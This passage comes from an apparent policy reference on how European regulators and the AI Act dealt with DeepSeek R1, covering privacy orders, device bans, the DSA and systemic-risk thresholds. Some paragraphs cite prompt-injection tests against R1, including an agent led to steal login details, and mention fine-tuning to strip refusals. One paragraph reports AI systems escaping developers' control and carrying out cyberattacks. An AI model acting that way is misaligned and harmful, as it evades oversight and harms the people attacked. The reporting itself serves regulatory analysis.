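The Garante had banned DeepSeek from processing Italian users' data, but the AGCM agreed with DeepSeek on the wording of the Italian sign-up page and did not mention the Garante's order in its decision.

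A third authority, the communications regulator AGCOM, also claimed jurisdiction. The AGCM had to ask it for an opinion because the practice took place online. In *Delibera n. 273/25/CONS* (2025), AGCOM declined to give one, arguing that DeepSeek works like a search engine and therefore comes under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, which AGCOM enforces in Italy. The AGCM replied that the search function is optional. When its officials typed "Ciao, come stai?" ("Hi, how are you?") into both services, Google returned results about a song by Dalida, while DeepSeek generated a reply to the greeting. AGCOM reserved the right to open its own case.

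Two Italian authorities argued over which of them was responsible for dealing with DeepSeek's false answers, but no Italian body seems to have claimed responsibility for addressing the harm that R1's correct answers might cause.

### What the Garante did not examine

All of the Garante's questions to DeepSeek were about personal data. It did not ask whether R1 could help someone make a weapon or carry out a cyberattack, or whether people might lose control of such a system. Those risks are outside its mandate, and it has never suggested otherwise. On privacy, it comes close to being an owner in this reference's sense. It had the mandate and the power to act, it did so within two days, and its president and the board member responsible for the case signed the order. But it still has to give the public a result from its investigation.

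R1's abilities mattered to the Garante only indirectly, because they made the app popular. Italians had been able to use DeepSeek's web chat for more than a year before the authority first questioned the company. By January 2025 the number of users had grown, and the Garante's press releases refer to millions of downloads and to the data of millions of Italians. The same privacy policy and number of users would have given the Garante the same grounds for an order even if the model had been much weaker.

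One of the Garante's questions might have extended its case from the chatbot to R1 itself. If DeepSeek had trained R1 unlawfully on Italians' personal data, the Garante could have objected to that training too. South Korea's regulator, for example, has ordered the destruction of AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data. But the Garante made no finding about training in its order, and even an order to delete R1 would have applied only to DeepSeek's own copies.

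The Garante can be defended on the grounds that it used the only enforceable law it had. Romano notes that the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025, which left the GDPR and Italy's privacy code. The AGCM was in a similar position. BDK Advokati's *AI hallucinations as a consumer protection issue* (2025) argues that the AI Act would not have required DeepSeek to warn users about hallucinations, so the AGCM turned to consumer law. Privacy law also allowed the Garante to act at once, without proving that anyone had been harmed.

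This is a good defence of the Garante, since waiting for a better law would have protected nobody. But the order does not help with frontier AI risk, and may even have slightly increased it. An Italian who switched from the app to a downloaded copy of R1 would have gained privacy but lost DeepSeek's filter, which stopped most jailbreaks in the company's own tests.

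## What other European regulators and cyber agencies did

Every data-protection authority in the EU had the power that Italy's Garante used against DeepSeek. Within a month of R1's release, authorities in a dozen other EU countries were looking into the service or had received complaints about it. But in their January 2026 survey, Christakis and Raj describe no other European order like the Garante's. Several governments and one parliament instead told their own staff to stop using DeepSeek at work.

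### Why no authority was in charge

TikTok has its European headquarters in Dublin, so under the one-stop shop Ireland's Data Protection Commission led the investigation into whether TikTok's transfers of Europeans' data to China were lawful. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the commission opened the inquiry in 2021 and sent a draft decision to the other authorities in February 2025.

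DeepSeek had no headquarters in the EU, so any data-protection authority there could act against it. The Star's *Berlin data protection authority joins moves against DeepSeek* (2025) gives this as the reason Meike Kamp, Berlin's data-protection commissioner, could take up the case herself. Germany's states have their own authorities, so even a single country could have several cases. Each authority could protect only people in its own territory, so the Garante's order did not protect users in France or Germany.

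A Viennese firm later became DeepSeek's EU representative, but this did not put Austria's data protection authority in charge. A representative deals with regulators and users on a company's behalf, and the GDPR does not treat it as an office of the company.

The lack of a lead authority had let Italy act quickly, but it also meant that no regulator had to finish the case. A regulator could send questions, get no useful answer and reasonably hope that another country's regulator would do better. Ireland's inquiry into TikTok was slow, but Ireland was clearly responsible for finishing it.

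### Questions, complaints and warnings

Christakis and Raj list these first steps by authorities outside Italy, all in January and February 2025:

| Country | What the authority did | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland | Asked DeepSeek for information | How it handled Irish users' data |
| France | Began to analyse the chatbot and planned to question the company | How the system worked and its privacy risks |
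| Belgium | Received a complaint from a consumer group and reportedly opened an investigation | Several, including weak protection for children |
| Netherlands | Warned users and announced an investigation | Storage of data in China |
| Luxembourg | Published advice for users | Lack of safeguards and of an EU representative |
| Greece | Opened an investigation at the request of a digital-rights group | Privacy and the handling of data |
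| Croatia | Asked DeepSeek for information | The handling of data |
| Poland | Began an analysis and advised "extreme caution" | Possible storage of data in China |
| Lithuania | Advised people to avoid the app or keep sensitive data out of it | Doubts about compliance with the GDPR |
| Spain and Portugal | Received complaints from consumer groups | Alleged breaches of the GDPR |
| Germany | Several state authorities opened a coordinated investigation | Compliance with the GDPR, starting with the EU representative |

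These inquiries produced few public results. Christakis and Raj found no information about what followed the Irish request, and wrote that European investigations were still under way a year later. Some authorities may have obtained changes without announcing them, since DeepSeek rewrote its privacy policy in mid-February, shortly after most of them had started asking questions.

Greece had the clearest success. On 21 May its data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to appoint an EU representative. A week later the company reported that it had done so, and the authority closed that part of its investigation the next day. Christakis and Raj conclude that regulators may get faster results from narrow demands with a clear test of compliance than from broad investigations. This is probably right, but the Greek authority had also picked one of the easiest GDPR duties to meet. DeepSeek could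 comply by hiring a firm to receive correspondence on its behalf, without changing how it used people's data.

Several authorities also spoke directly to the public, which is unusual for them. Aleid Wolfsen, who chairs the Dutch authority, pointed out that users who upload documents about other people may be sending those people's data to China without their knowledge, and might then be responsible for a breach. The authority in the German state of Hesse published general advice on AI services from outside the EU, without naming DeepSeek. Authorities can issue warnings like these quickly and without the company's cooperation, but the warnings leave users to manage the risk, and many users will never see them.

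Luxembourg's authority, the CNPD, did not impose a ban, but it advised users not to type personal or confidential information into the web version and organisations to avoid installing the model's files on their systems. The CNPD was unusual among European regulators in addressing the weights as well as the service. Christakis notes in *DeepSeek and the China data question* that the security company Protect AI found no vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's official R1 files, but did find altered copies on Hugging Face that could run arbitrary code on a user's machine. These copies were a security reason for caution, though the risk is to the person who installs the model and has little to do with how capable R1 is.

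It is unclear whether any of this reduced the use of DeepSeek. Christakis and Raj think that regulators, security warnings and bans together helped to keep its share of Western markets low, but ChatGPT's long head start may explain as much. They also cite a 960% rise in downloads of DeepSeek's models in the nine months after R1's release as a sign that regulators had no visible effect worldwide. That figure, from CAISI, is poor evidence of whether the privacy authorities' actions worked, because it counts downloads of weights from Hugging Face, which they had not tried to restrict. Their actions concerned the chatbot.

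DeepSeek's written policies continued to improve. In his later article, Christakis reports that the privacy policy now gives EU users a right to keep their data out of training, and that the terms of use mention a setting for this. He adds that it is not yet clear how authorities could check that DeepSeek honours such requests.

### The attempt to coordinate

The national authorities discussed DeepSeek at an EDPB meeting in Brussels on 11 February 2025, twelve days after Italy's order. The published minutes, *102nd Plenary meeting* (2025), show that the chair asked members what they were doing and that several were looking into the company. One authority said AI development need not conflict with the GDPR, and another wanted clearer answers on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together. A third mentioned complaints by NOYB, an Austrian privacy group, about data going to companies in China.

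The members then agreed to widen the remit of a task force they had set up in 2023 to coordinate their work on ChatGPT, so that it also covered DeepSeek. They also decided to create a "quick response team" for urgent and sensitive matters, provided it would not limit any authority's power to act alone.

The EDPB's members filled in the details on 13 March, when the ChatGPT group became the Generative AI Enforcement Task Force, according to the EDPB's *103rd Plenary meeting* (2025). The task force would concentrate on companies without an establishment in the EU and eventually report on its work. The members had therefore recognised the gap that DeepSeek exposed, but a task force for sharing information does not make any one authority responsible for the case. A lead authority has to circulate a draft decision, and the EDPB can settle a dispute over that draft with a binding ruling, but no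 authority had to write such a draft about DeepSeek.

The quick response team was meant to let authorities contact one another quickly and "present a united front". The official who presented the plan stressed that the team was not for substantive work on the cases that had prompted it. Each authority could send up to two people, and the trial would last six months. Most members wanted to use a messaging app, but they could not choose one until a data-protection officer had assessed it.

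The EDPB's minutes suggest that it responded to DeepSeek more slowly than Christakis and Raj imply when they cite its reaction as evidence that coordination and speed pay off. Italy had finished its emergency action before the members first discussed DeepSeek, and they took until mid-March to agree on how to contact each other in the next emergency. The team came too late to help with DeepSeek, though it might help with a future case.

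The published minutes record no discussion of what R1 could do. Some passages are redacted, but it would have been odd for privacy regulators to discuss it.

### Berlin's notice to Apple and Google

The Berlin authority went further than any other outside Italy. On 6 May 2025 it asked DeepSeek to remove its apps from the German app stores, stop sending users' data to China, or meet the GDPR's conditions for sending it there. DeepSeek refused the request.

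In a press release of 27 June, Kamp argued that the GDPR applied because DeepSeek offered its app in the German stores with a German description, and the app worked in German (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025). This is firmer evidence of an intention to serve local users than the Garante had relied on in Italy.

DeepSeek allegedly breached Article 46(1) of the GDPR. The European Commission has not recognised China's data protection as adequate, so a company that transfers personal data there usually needs other safeguards, such as a binding contract with the recipient, and users must have enforceable rights. Kamp found that DeepSeek had not shown that Germans' data had equivalent protection in China, given the authorities' wide access to company data and users' lack of legal remedies.

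The usual penalty for a GDPR breach is a fine, and heise online's *Berlin data protection authority wants DeepSeek to be blocked in app stores* called a block a novelty. Kamp decided against a fine because she could not have enforced it in China, according to The Edge Singapore (2025). Fines can also be overturned in Europe, and by June 2026 the Court of Rome had annulled the Garante's fine on OpenAI.

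On 27 June Kamp reported the DeepSeek app as illegal content to the Irish subsidiaries through which Apple and Google run their app stores. She did so under Article 16 of the DSA, which lets anyone notify an online platform of content they consider illegal and requires the platform to review the notice and decide what to do. She had coordinated the notices with the authorities of Baden-Württemberg, Rhineland-Palatinate and Bremen, and had told the Federal Network Agency, which enforces the DSA in Germany.

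The idea was reasonable because the DSA's definition of illegal content covers information connected with a service that breaks EU law, and that could include an app-store page. But even if it had succeeded completely, Germans could still have used DeepSeek's website, people who already had the app would probably have kept it, and the weights would have remained on Hugging Face.

In August Google said it did not intend to remove the app, and Apple had not answered, according to Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back*. Both companies eventually refused. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection said in its annual report for 2025 that it would next file a complaint under Article 20 of the DSA, which requires platforms to reconsider such decisions when someone objects. If that failed, it could take the matter to an out-of-court dispute body under Article 21. These bodies cannot impose a settlement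 under the DSA, so Apple and Google could refuse to remove the app at every stage of Berlin's planned route.

### Whether Berlin had the law right

Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, has made two objections to Berlin's action, one about the alleged breach and the other about the use of the DSA.

His argument that DeepSeek does not "transfer" data when it collects it directly from users rests on the EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2021 on the Interplay between the application of Article 3* (2023), which set three conditions for a transfer:

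1. A company that is subject to the GDPR for the processing in question acts as the exporter.
2. The exporter sends or makes available personal data to another company, the importer.
3. The importer is outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway).

The guidelines illustrate this with Maria, who lives in Italy and orders clothes from the website of a foreign company with no presence in the EU. She gives the company her own data, so there is no exporter and no transfer. The company must still obey the rest of the GDPR, but the rules on transfers, including Article 46, do not apply. A German who types a question into DeepSeek seems to be in much the same position.

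But in the next example in the same guidelines, a foreign company also collects the data directly, then uses a processor (a firm that handles data on its behalf) outside the EU. The EDPB treats that second step as a transfer. Berlin's press release and annual report both state that DeepSeek passes users' data to Chinese processors, and the annual report puts particular weight on this.

Evidence from South Korea makes Berlin's claim plausible. South Korea's privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had sent user information, including the full text of prompts, to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud company owned by TikTok's parent, ByteDance. DeepSeek said it did this for security and to improve its interface. It told the regulator that it had blocked new transfers of prompts from 10 April 2025, almost a month before Berlin's request. Berlin has not published enough about its findings to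 show which processors it meant or whether they were still receiving Germans' data in June.

Berlin's case therefore looks weak if it is about users sending data to DeepSeek, and stronger if it is about DeepSeek passing that data on. But even the stronger version does not address Kamp's main worry, that the Chinese state could demand the data. If DeepSeek stopped using outside processors and kept everything on its own servers in Hangzhou, there would be no transfer under the guidelines, but that risk would remain. The GDPR's article on security, which the Garante had used, fits this worry better.

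Christakis also objects that Berlin used the wrong part of the DSA. An Article 16 notice does not oblige a platform to remove anything. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* summarises his view that such notices push Apple and Google to judge complicated privacy disputes. An app could also be illegal content in one member state and acceptable in another if their authorities disagreed.

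He proposes that authorities use their ordinary GDPR powers whenever a company has an EU office or cooperates. If a company has no EU office and doesn't cooperate, authorities could use an order under Article 9 of the DSA as a last resort. Unlike a notice, an order must include reasons and identify specific content, and the platform can challenge it in court.

In its annual report, Berlin defends its notice as a pragmatic way to deal with serious breaches by combining EU digital laws. It could also answer the proposal on legal grounds, though it does not do so in the report. Article 9 sets out what an order must contain, but the power to issue one must come from another law. The GDPR lets Kamp give orders to companies that control or process personal data. Apple and Google control their own customers' data but do not handle people's chats with DeepSeek, so it is doubtful that she could have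 ordered them to remove the app because of those chats.

Even so, Christakis was right about what the notice could achieve. Under Article 16, a notice makes a platform legally aware of illegal content only if a careful company could see the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". Deciding whether DeepSeek transfers data requires such an examination, because the EDPB's examples support different answers. Apple and Google therefore had a defensible legal reason to refuse, as well as a commercial one.

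Kamp also had GDPR powers she had not used. She could have issued a formal order like the Garante's, which would have bound DeepSeek even if she could not enforce it, and would have given Apple and Google a regulator's binding decision to consider. The order might still have failed, because DeepSeek seems to have kept serving Italians after the Garante's order, and Kamp had no better means of reaching the company than the Garante did.

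### Bans on official devices

Governments could restrict DeepSeek much more easily among their own employees. A ministry can decide which software goes on its phones without proving a breach of the law or needing cooperation from DeepSeek, Apple or Google.

The Dutch government barred civil servants from using DeepSeek on official devices in February 2025, citing espionage. The Danish parliament banned it from the phones, tablets and computers it issues, because of possible surveillance of parliamentary data. In Belgium, the minister for government modernisation, Vanessa Matz, ordered federal employees to uninstall DeepSeek from their work devices after the national cyber agency assessed the risk. Matz called the step preventive. In the statement that Christakis and Raj quote, she spoke of vigilance and trust in government but did not describe a specific threat.

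The Czech Republic acted later, in July 2025, but with more legal force. It took two measures, which the press tended to report as one.

On 9 July 2025, the Czech cabinet banned certain DeepSeek products from state-owned devices. Prime Minister Petr Fiala announced the ban, which followed a recommendation from the cyber agency, NÚKIB, according to Expats.cz's *Czech government bans China's DeepSeek AI, warns of security risks* (2025).

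NÚKIB then published its own formal warning under the Cyber Security Act on 10 July. The warning covers devices with access to critical information infrastructure, the systems behind essential services, and other important information systems (NÚKIB, 2025), so it applies to organisations outside the central government. An electricity company with such systems must assess the threat and take measures against it, but does not automatically have to ban DeepSeek. The accompanying guidance, *Metodika k varovani pred nekterymi produkty spolecnosti DeepSeek ze dne 10.7.2025*, is not meant for public bodies under the cabinet's ban, which has greater legal force.

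NÚKIB rated the threat as "High" and its probability as likely to very likely, according to bne IntelliNews' *Czech government bans DeepSeek in public administration* (2025). NÚKIB's director, Lukáš Kintr, said there was "a completely justified reason for concern" because Chinese law allows the authorities access to the data that DeepSeek holds, as reported in Radio Prague International's *Cyber Office warns against using products from Chinese company DeepSeek*.

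NÚKIB distinguished the DeepSeek service from the model weights more clearly than any other body that restricted DeepSeek in the EU, by exempting open models that run locally. Its warning also exempts security testing and research, as Charles University in Prague told staff and students in its *Warning relating to the use of certain “DeepSeek” products* (2025). The exemption for local models makes sense if the danger is that data will reach China.

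It makes less sense as a judgement that the weights are safe. Christakis describes a test by the Finnish security company WithSecure in which 77% of attempts to slip hidden instructions into R1's input succeeded, compared with 27% for o1-preview. CAISI later ran R1-0528 as an agent and found that malicious text led it to try to steal users' login details in 37% of cases, compared with an average of 4% for the leading American models. An office that let a local copy of R1 read its incoming email would face this risk even if no data went to DeepSeek. NÚKIB could not have known CAISI's results in July, but concerns about R1's safeguards had been public since January.

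Some American bodies were stricter. In August 2025 the University of Idaho, following requirements from the US Department of Energy, banned DeepSeek's products from devices owned by the department. The ban explicitly covered downloadable open-weight models. Christakis and Raj describe no comparable ban in the EU.

The European cyber agencies and governments cited espionage, surveillance and Chinese state access to data. The privacy authorities cited unlawful processing, poor information for users, storage in China and weak protection for children. In their published reasons, none of them mentioned help with weapons or large-scale cyberattacks, or a loss of human control. The privacy authorities' omission follows from their mandate, as the Garante's did. A cyber agency has more reason to care whether a free model makes hacking easier, because it would have to deal with the attacks. NÚKIB may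 well have studied this in private, but its warning covers the risks to Czech organisations that use DeepSeek, not what criminals or foreign states might do with R1.

NÚKIB's *Warning* (2025), issued on 3 September, is broader. It concerns the transfer of data to China and the remote administration of equipment from there, whichever company makes the product. NÚKIB's report on the year mentions both warnings together and gives the September one more weight. The agency had extended its concern about DeepSeek to other technology with links to China, rather than to other powerful AI models that anyone can download.

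## Whether the EU AI Act and the AI Office covered R1

The AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, had the job of examining what AI models can do. It supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. On 29 January 2025, the day before Italy's order, the news service MLex published *China's DeepSeek faces EU AI Office regulatory scrutiny across range of risks* (Bertuzzi, 2025), which reported on an internal AI Office document about DeepSeek. The Office was monitoring the company closely and was concerned about government surveillance, military uses, misuse by malicious actors, and the chance that DeepSeek would speed up the global AI race and lead competitors to compromise on safety.

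So someone in Brussels had recognised R1 as a possible frontier AI risk within nine days of its release. But the AI Act covers only part of the Office's list. It excludes military uses and does not make developers responsible for how their competitors react. Misuse is the risk on the list that best matches the Act. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Commission's examples of the "systemic risks" the Act addresses include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control and cyber offence.

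### What the Office could do, and when

The rules for general-purpose models took effect in stages:

| Date | What began or begins |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers that release a general-purpose model from this date |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 |

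In January 2025, the Office could read DeepSeek's papers and write to the company, but the Act did not require DeepSeek to answer. The Office can now demand information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a developer to correct faults or reduce risks, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

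DeepSeek released R1 six months before the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models began, so the company has until August 2027, two and a half years after the release, to meet them. Even then, it would not have to retrain R1 if doing so were impossible or disproportionately burdensome, according to a summary of the Commission's guidance by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

A two-year grace period makes little sense for a model like R1, which OpenAI's o3 had far outperformed on METR's tasks before the duties began. Such a period may be reasonable for a product that people use for a decade.

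### A new model or a later version of V3

The Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on the *provider*, meaning whoever develops such a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name, whether paid or free. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and can generate language. R1 easily meets both conditions. A provider can be based anywhere, and offering a model as a direct download can count as putting it on the market.

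DeepSeek told Italy's Garante that it had never planned to enter the Italian market, but this would not help it much under the AI Act. As the law firm Paul, Weiss explains, a developer outside the EU can avoid being the provider only by stating clearly and unequivocally that nobody may place the model on the EU market, and R1's MIT licence contains no such statement. If DeepSeek had made one, a company that integrated R1 into a product and sold it in Europe anyway would have become the provider. The AI Office might have preferred that, because a company like Microsoft is much easier to reach than DeepSeek.

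Whether R1 was a new model was less obvious, since DeepSeek had made it by training V3 further. Laura Caroli discussed this in her CSIS article before the Commission had answered the question. She wrote that DeepSeek would only have to add information about its changes to the existing documentation if R1 was just a fine-tuned model, but that the full rules for general-purpose models would apply if the extra training was sophisticated enough to create a new model.

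She preferred to treat R1 as a model in its own right, so that other models made the same way would also have to follow the rules. But she saw why the EU might choose differently. If the Act hardly applied to such models, European start-ups could build them cheaply while OpenAI and Meta had the heaviest duties. The French company Mistral had welcomed R1 as proof that small developers could compete. On the day MLex revealed the AI Office's worries, the Commission published a plan to make Europe more competitive, in which AI had a key role.

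In July 2025 the Commission took a different approach from both of Caroli's options. Under its guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large *pre-training run*, the long first stage in which it learns from a huge body of text, and anything the same developer does to it afterwards produces a later version of the same model. R1 and V3 are therefore one model in the Commission's view, and DeepSeek is its provider.

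The European Commission acknowledges in its FAQ that a new version of a model may still qualify for the 2027 deadline if it comes from a pre-training run whose first model was on the market before August 2025. DeepSeek released V3.1 in August 2025, after the duties had begun, but built it on V3's base model, so it can probably claim the extra two years for that version too.

Someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough guide, the Commission looks for a modification that used more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For V3, a third would cost about $1.9 million at the chip rental price DeepSeek assumed.

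This test can miss modifications that greatly change what a model can do. Turning V3 into R1 took about 5% as much computing as training V3, yet brought it level with o1 at mathematics. Another company doing the same work on V3 would have fallen far below the one-third threshold. So would anyone who fine-tunes R1 to remove its refusals, which takes even less computing. Because the threshold is only indicative, the Commission could still argue that removing refusals significantly changes the systemic risk, but it has written that few modifications currently qualify.

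The guidelines show developers how the Commission intends to enforce the Act. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### Whether R1 counts as open source

The Act exempts open-source models from some duties. A model qualifies if its licence lets people access, use, modify and distribute it, and if its developer publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. R1 seems to meet these conditions, as Caroli concluded in her CSIS article.

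Caroli saw DeepSeek's privacy policy as the one obstacle to the exemption. A recital in the Act denies the exemption to AI that a company sells or has "otherwise monetised", which includes using personal data for anything except improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. DeepSeek's policy also allowed it to use personal data to comply with its legal obligations and to perform tasks in the public interest. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not bind them as its articles do, and Caroli thought these additional uses would rule out the exemption if the AI Office gave enough weight to the recital.

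Her argument is stronger for the DeepSeek service than for the weights. The privacy policy covers people who use the app or website, but someone who downloads R1 and runs it at home gives DeepSeek no personal data. The Commission's later guidance also points towards an exemption for the weights. A developer loses the exemption by charging for access to the model or for support needed to use it, but Paul, Weiss note that a developer may sell a premium version alongside the free one. DeepSeek's paid API looks similar to such a version.

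Thirty-one members of the European Parliament (MEPs) wanted a stricter definition of open source. In an April 2025 letter, reproduced in the Open Source Initiative's *Mislabelling of Open Source AI and consequences for enforcement* (2025), they urged the Commission not to accept models as open source if their makers restricted their use or withheld code and information about training data. Their main example was Meta's Llama, whose licence restricts its use. R1's licence has no such restrictions, but DeepSeek withheld its training data and some of its code, so R1 would probably fail the MEPs' test. However, the Act's own list of what a developer must publish does not mention training data.

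The dispute matters less than it might seem, because few of the duties at stake have anything to do with danger:

| Duty | Ordinary general-purpose model | Open-source model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
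| A policy on respecting copyright | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A public summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Testing for systemic risks and reducing them | No | No | Yes |
| Reporting serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity for the model and its hardware | No | No | Yes |

If R1 is open source and poses no systemic risk, the Act will require DeepSeek to provide a copyright policy and a description of its training data in August 2027. Neither would show whether R1 can help with a cyberattack. The Act would require DeepSeek to investigate that only if R1 counted as a model with systemic risk, in which case the open-source exemption would no longer apply.

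### Whether R1 poses systemic risk

The Act defines systemic risk as large-scale risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act uses training compute as a proxy. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

A standard approximation gives the figure for V3:

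*training compute ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens*

*6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP*

The 6 is roughly the number of operations that training takes per active weight for each token. Predicting the next token takes two, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards from the error to adjust the weights takes about four more.

V3's estimated training compute is a third of the threshold. Judging by DeepSeek's spending, R1's extra training would add about 5%. V3's figure is low because the model uses only a fraction of its weights at a time. A conventional model that used all 671 billion weights at once would have needed about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train on the same data, six times the threshold.

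OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek trained on its models' outputs does not change the answer. A developer has to count the computing used to generate training text that isn't publicly accessible, but not the computing used to train the model that generated it. A model of V3's size uses about 74 billion FLOP to generate one token. It would have had to generate about 90 trillion tokens to bring the total to 10²⁵ FLOP, six times as many as V3 trained on.

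The presumption therefore does not apply to R1, and DeepSeek did not have to notify the Commission. But the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria, listed in an annex to the Act, include the model's number of weights, the size and quality of its training data, its autonomy and use of tools, and its number of registered users.

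In early 2025, it would have been reasonable to argue for designating R1. The model was very large, was trained on a huge body of text, and performed about as well as o1 on maths and code. *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, an analysis that spring by the law firm Pinsent Masons, said the Commission was highly likely to consider a designation. One reason against designation was that METR found R1 no better at acting autonomously than models already available. The user criterion is also hard to apply to an open-weight model, because people who download the weights do not register with anyone.

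Timing was a bigger obstacle to designating R1 than any of these difficulties. The Commission expects the threshold for high-impact capabilities to rise as the best models improve. R1 was closest to that threshold in January 2025, but the rules on designation did not apply until August, when stronger models had overtaken it. Designating R1 today would be hard to justify because it is now far behind the most advanced models.

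A designation might also not have achieved much. DeepSeek would have had to test R1 for systemic risks, reduce them and report serious incidents, which would at least have produced evidence. But part of the cybersecurity duty is to prevent theft of the model, which is pointless when anyone can download it. DeepSeek could have improved the next version of R1, but not the copies people already had.

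### The Commission's second thoughts about the threshold

R1 made the Commission reconsider the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. Thomas Regnier, a spokesperson, told Pinsent Masons in spring 2025 that many models were probably now above it, while DeepSeek had shown that a developer could reach frontier capabilities with less compute. He added that the threshold should change over time, that the Commission should supplement it with capability benchmarks, and that the AI Office could already designate models based on what they can do.

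The two trends Regnier described require opposite changes to the threshold. Raising it would spare the growing number of ordinary models above it from the heaviest duties, but would also exempt more of the efficient models like R1. Lowering it enough to include R1 would mean cutting it by about two-thirds, which would impose those duties on many more developers. Pinsent Masons thought an increase would fit the political mood. The US vice-president, JD Vance, had attacked European AI rules as paralysing, and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had promised to cut red tape.

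The Commission kept the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP in its July 2025 guidelines, which describe compute as an "imperfect proxy" for capabilities and leave open the possibility of adding other measures later. There is no sign that it has changed the threshold since. An efficient model like R1 still comes under the strictest rules only if the Commission notices and designates it.

Using a compute threshold is defensible because developers can calculate how much computing power a model will need before they start training, whereas a capability test needs a finished model and an agreed set of questions. But it also makes it more important that the Office can find and test models below the threshold.

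### The Commission's answer about censorship

The Commission was more specific about how another law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), applies to DeepSeek. In April 2025 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, replied in writing to MEPs who had asked about the censorship built into DeepSeek's models. The DSA does not cover a language model on its own, but according to MLex's *EU services integrating DeepSeek could be violating DSA's freedom-of-expression rules* (2025), she wrote that integrating these models into a platform could bring the whole service under the DSA and might breach it, because the censorship conflicts with the law's principles.

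Virkkunen's answer gives the Commission a way to act against companies in Europe instead of DeepSeek. If a social network used a copy of R1 to answer its users' questions, and the copy refused to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, the Commission could raise this with the network without having to show who was responsible for the model.

The AI Act's model rules offer no such alternative, since they apply only to the provider. Microsoft hosts R1 for customers but did not develop it, so the AI Office cannot use those rules to make Microsoft test it for systemic risks. Microsoft may have separate duties for AI products it builds with R1. The Commission therefore has a clearer way to deal with a European platform over R1's refusals to discuss Chinese history than over information the model might give about explosives.

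### What the Office did about DeepSeek

There is no public record of the AI Office designating a DeepSeek model, publishing a test of one or formally questioning the company. Christakis and Raj reviewed official reactions a year after R1's release and summarised steps by privacy regulators, cyber agencies and national-security bodies, but none under the AI Act. The Office might have questioned DeepSeek informally, as it did with other developers, and the company might have answered in private.

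The AI Office gave DeepSeek no orders before August 2026 because it had no enforcement powers until then. This does not explain why it published no assessment of R1, since anyone could download the model. The Office therefore did not need the power to demand access to models, one of the most important it has since gained. METR, a private group, published its results within seven weeks, and CAISI, the nearest American counterpart to the Office's safety staff, followed in September 2025. In Europe, INSAIT and LatticeFlow tested small DeepSeek models, but as outside researchers.

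The Office first used its formal powers on 24 August 2026, when it sent requests for information to developers, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU. The Office asked developers whose models pose systemic risk additional questions about the duties that apply to them.

Virkkunen described two sets of requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect those models from theft, what access they give outside testers and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright law. These companies had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered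 informal questions.

Virkkunen did not name any of the companies, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek was among them. If the Office did write to DeepSeek, the letter probably concerned its newer models. V4.1-Flash, which appeared in September 2026, handles images as well as text and almost certainly comes from a later pre-training run than V3. If so, DeepSeek cannot use the 2027 deadline for it and would have needed at least a copyright policy and a training-data summary from the day of release. If training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, DeepSeek would also have had to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that it would exceed that threshold.

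DeepSeek would not be the only developer to ignore such duties. In *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026), an Office official complained that larger developers were hesitant to share information, including the mandatory summary of training data. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* found that OpenAI, Google and xAI had all failed to publish one. These companies have far more business in Europe to lose than DeepSeek does.

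The American companies OpenAI and Anthropic were the first that the Commission is known to have questioned individually. In October 2026 it demanded information from them after AI systems had escaped their developers' control and carried out cyberattacks (dpa-AFX, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). According to Constantin (*‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026), lawyers disputed whether the AI Act covered this.

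The AI Office still comes closer to owning frontier AI risk, in this reference's sense, than any other EU body. It has had a mandate to assess capabilities since August 2025 and strong powers since August 2026, and Virkkunen answers for it in Parliament. But it had neither the mandate nor the powers when R1 came out, and it cannot enforce the Act's duties for R1 until August 2027. The only public evidence on whether it acted is one leaked document.

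### Mythos and the Office's capacity

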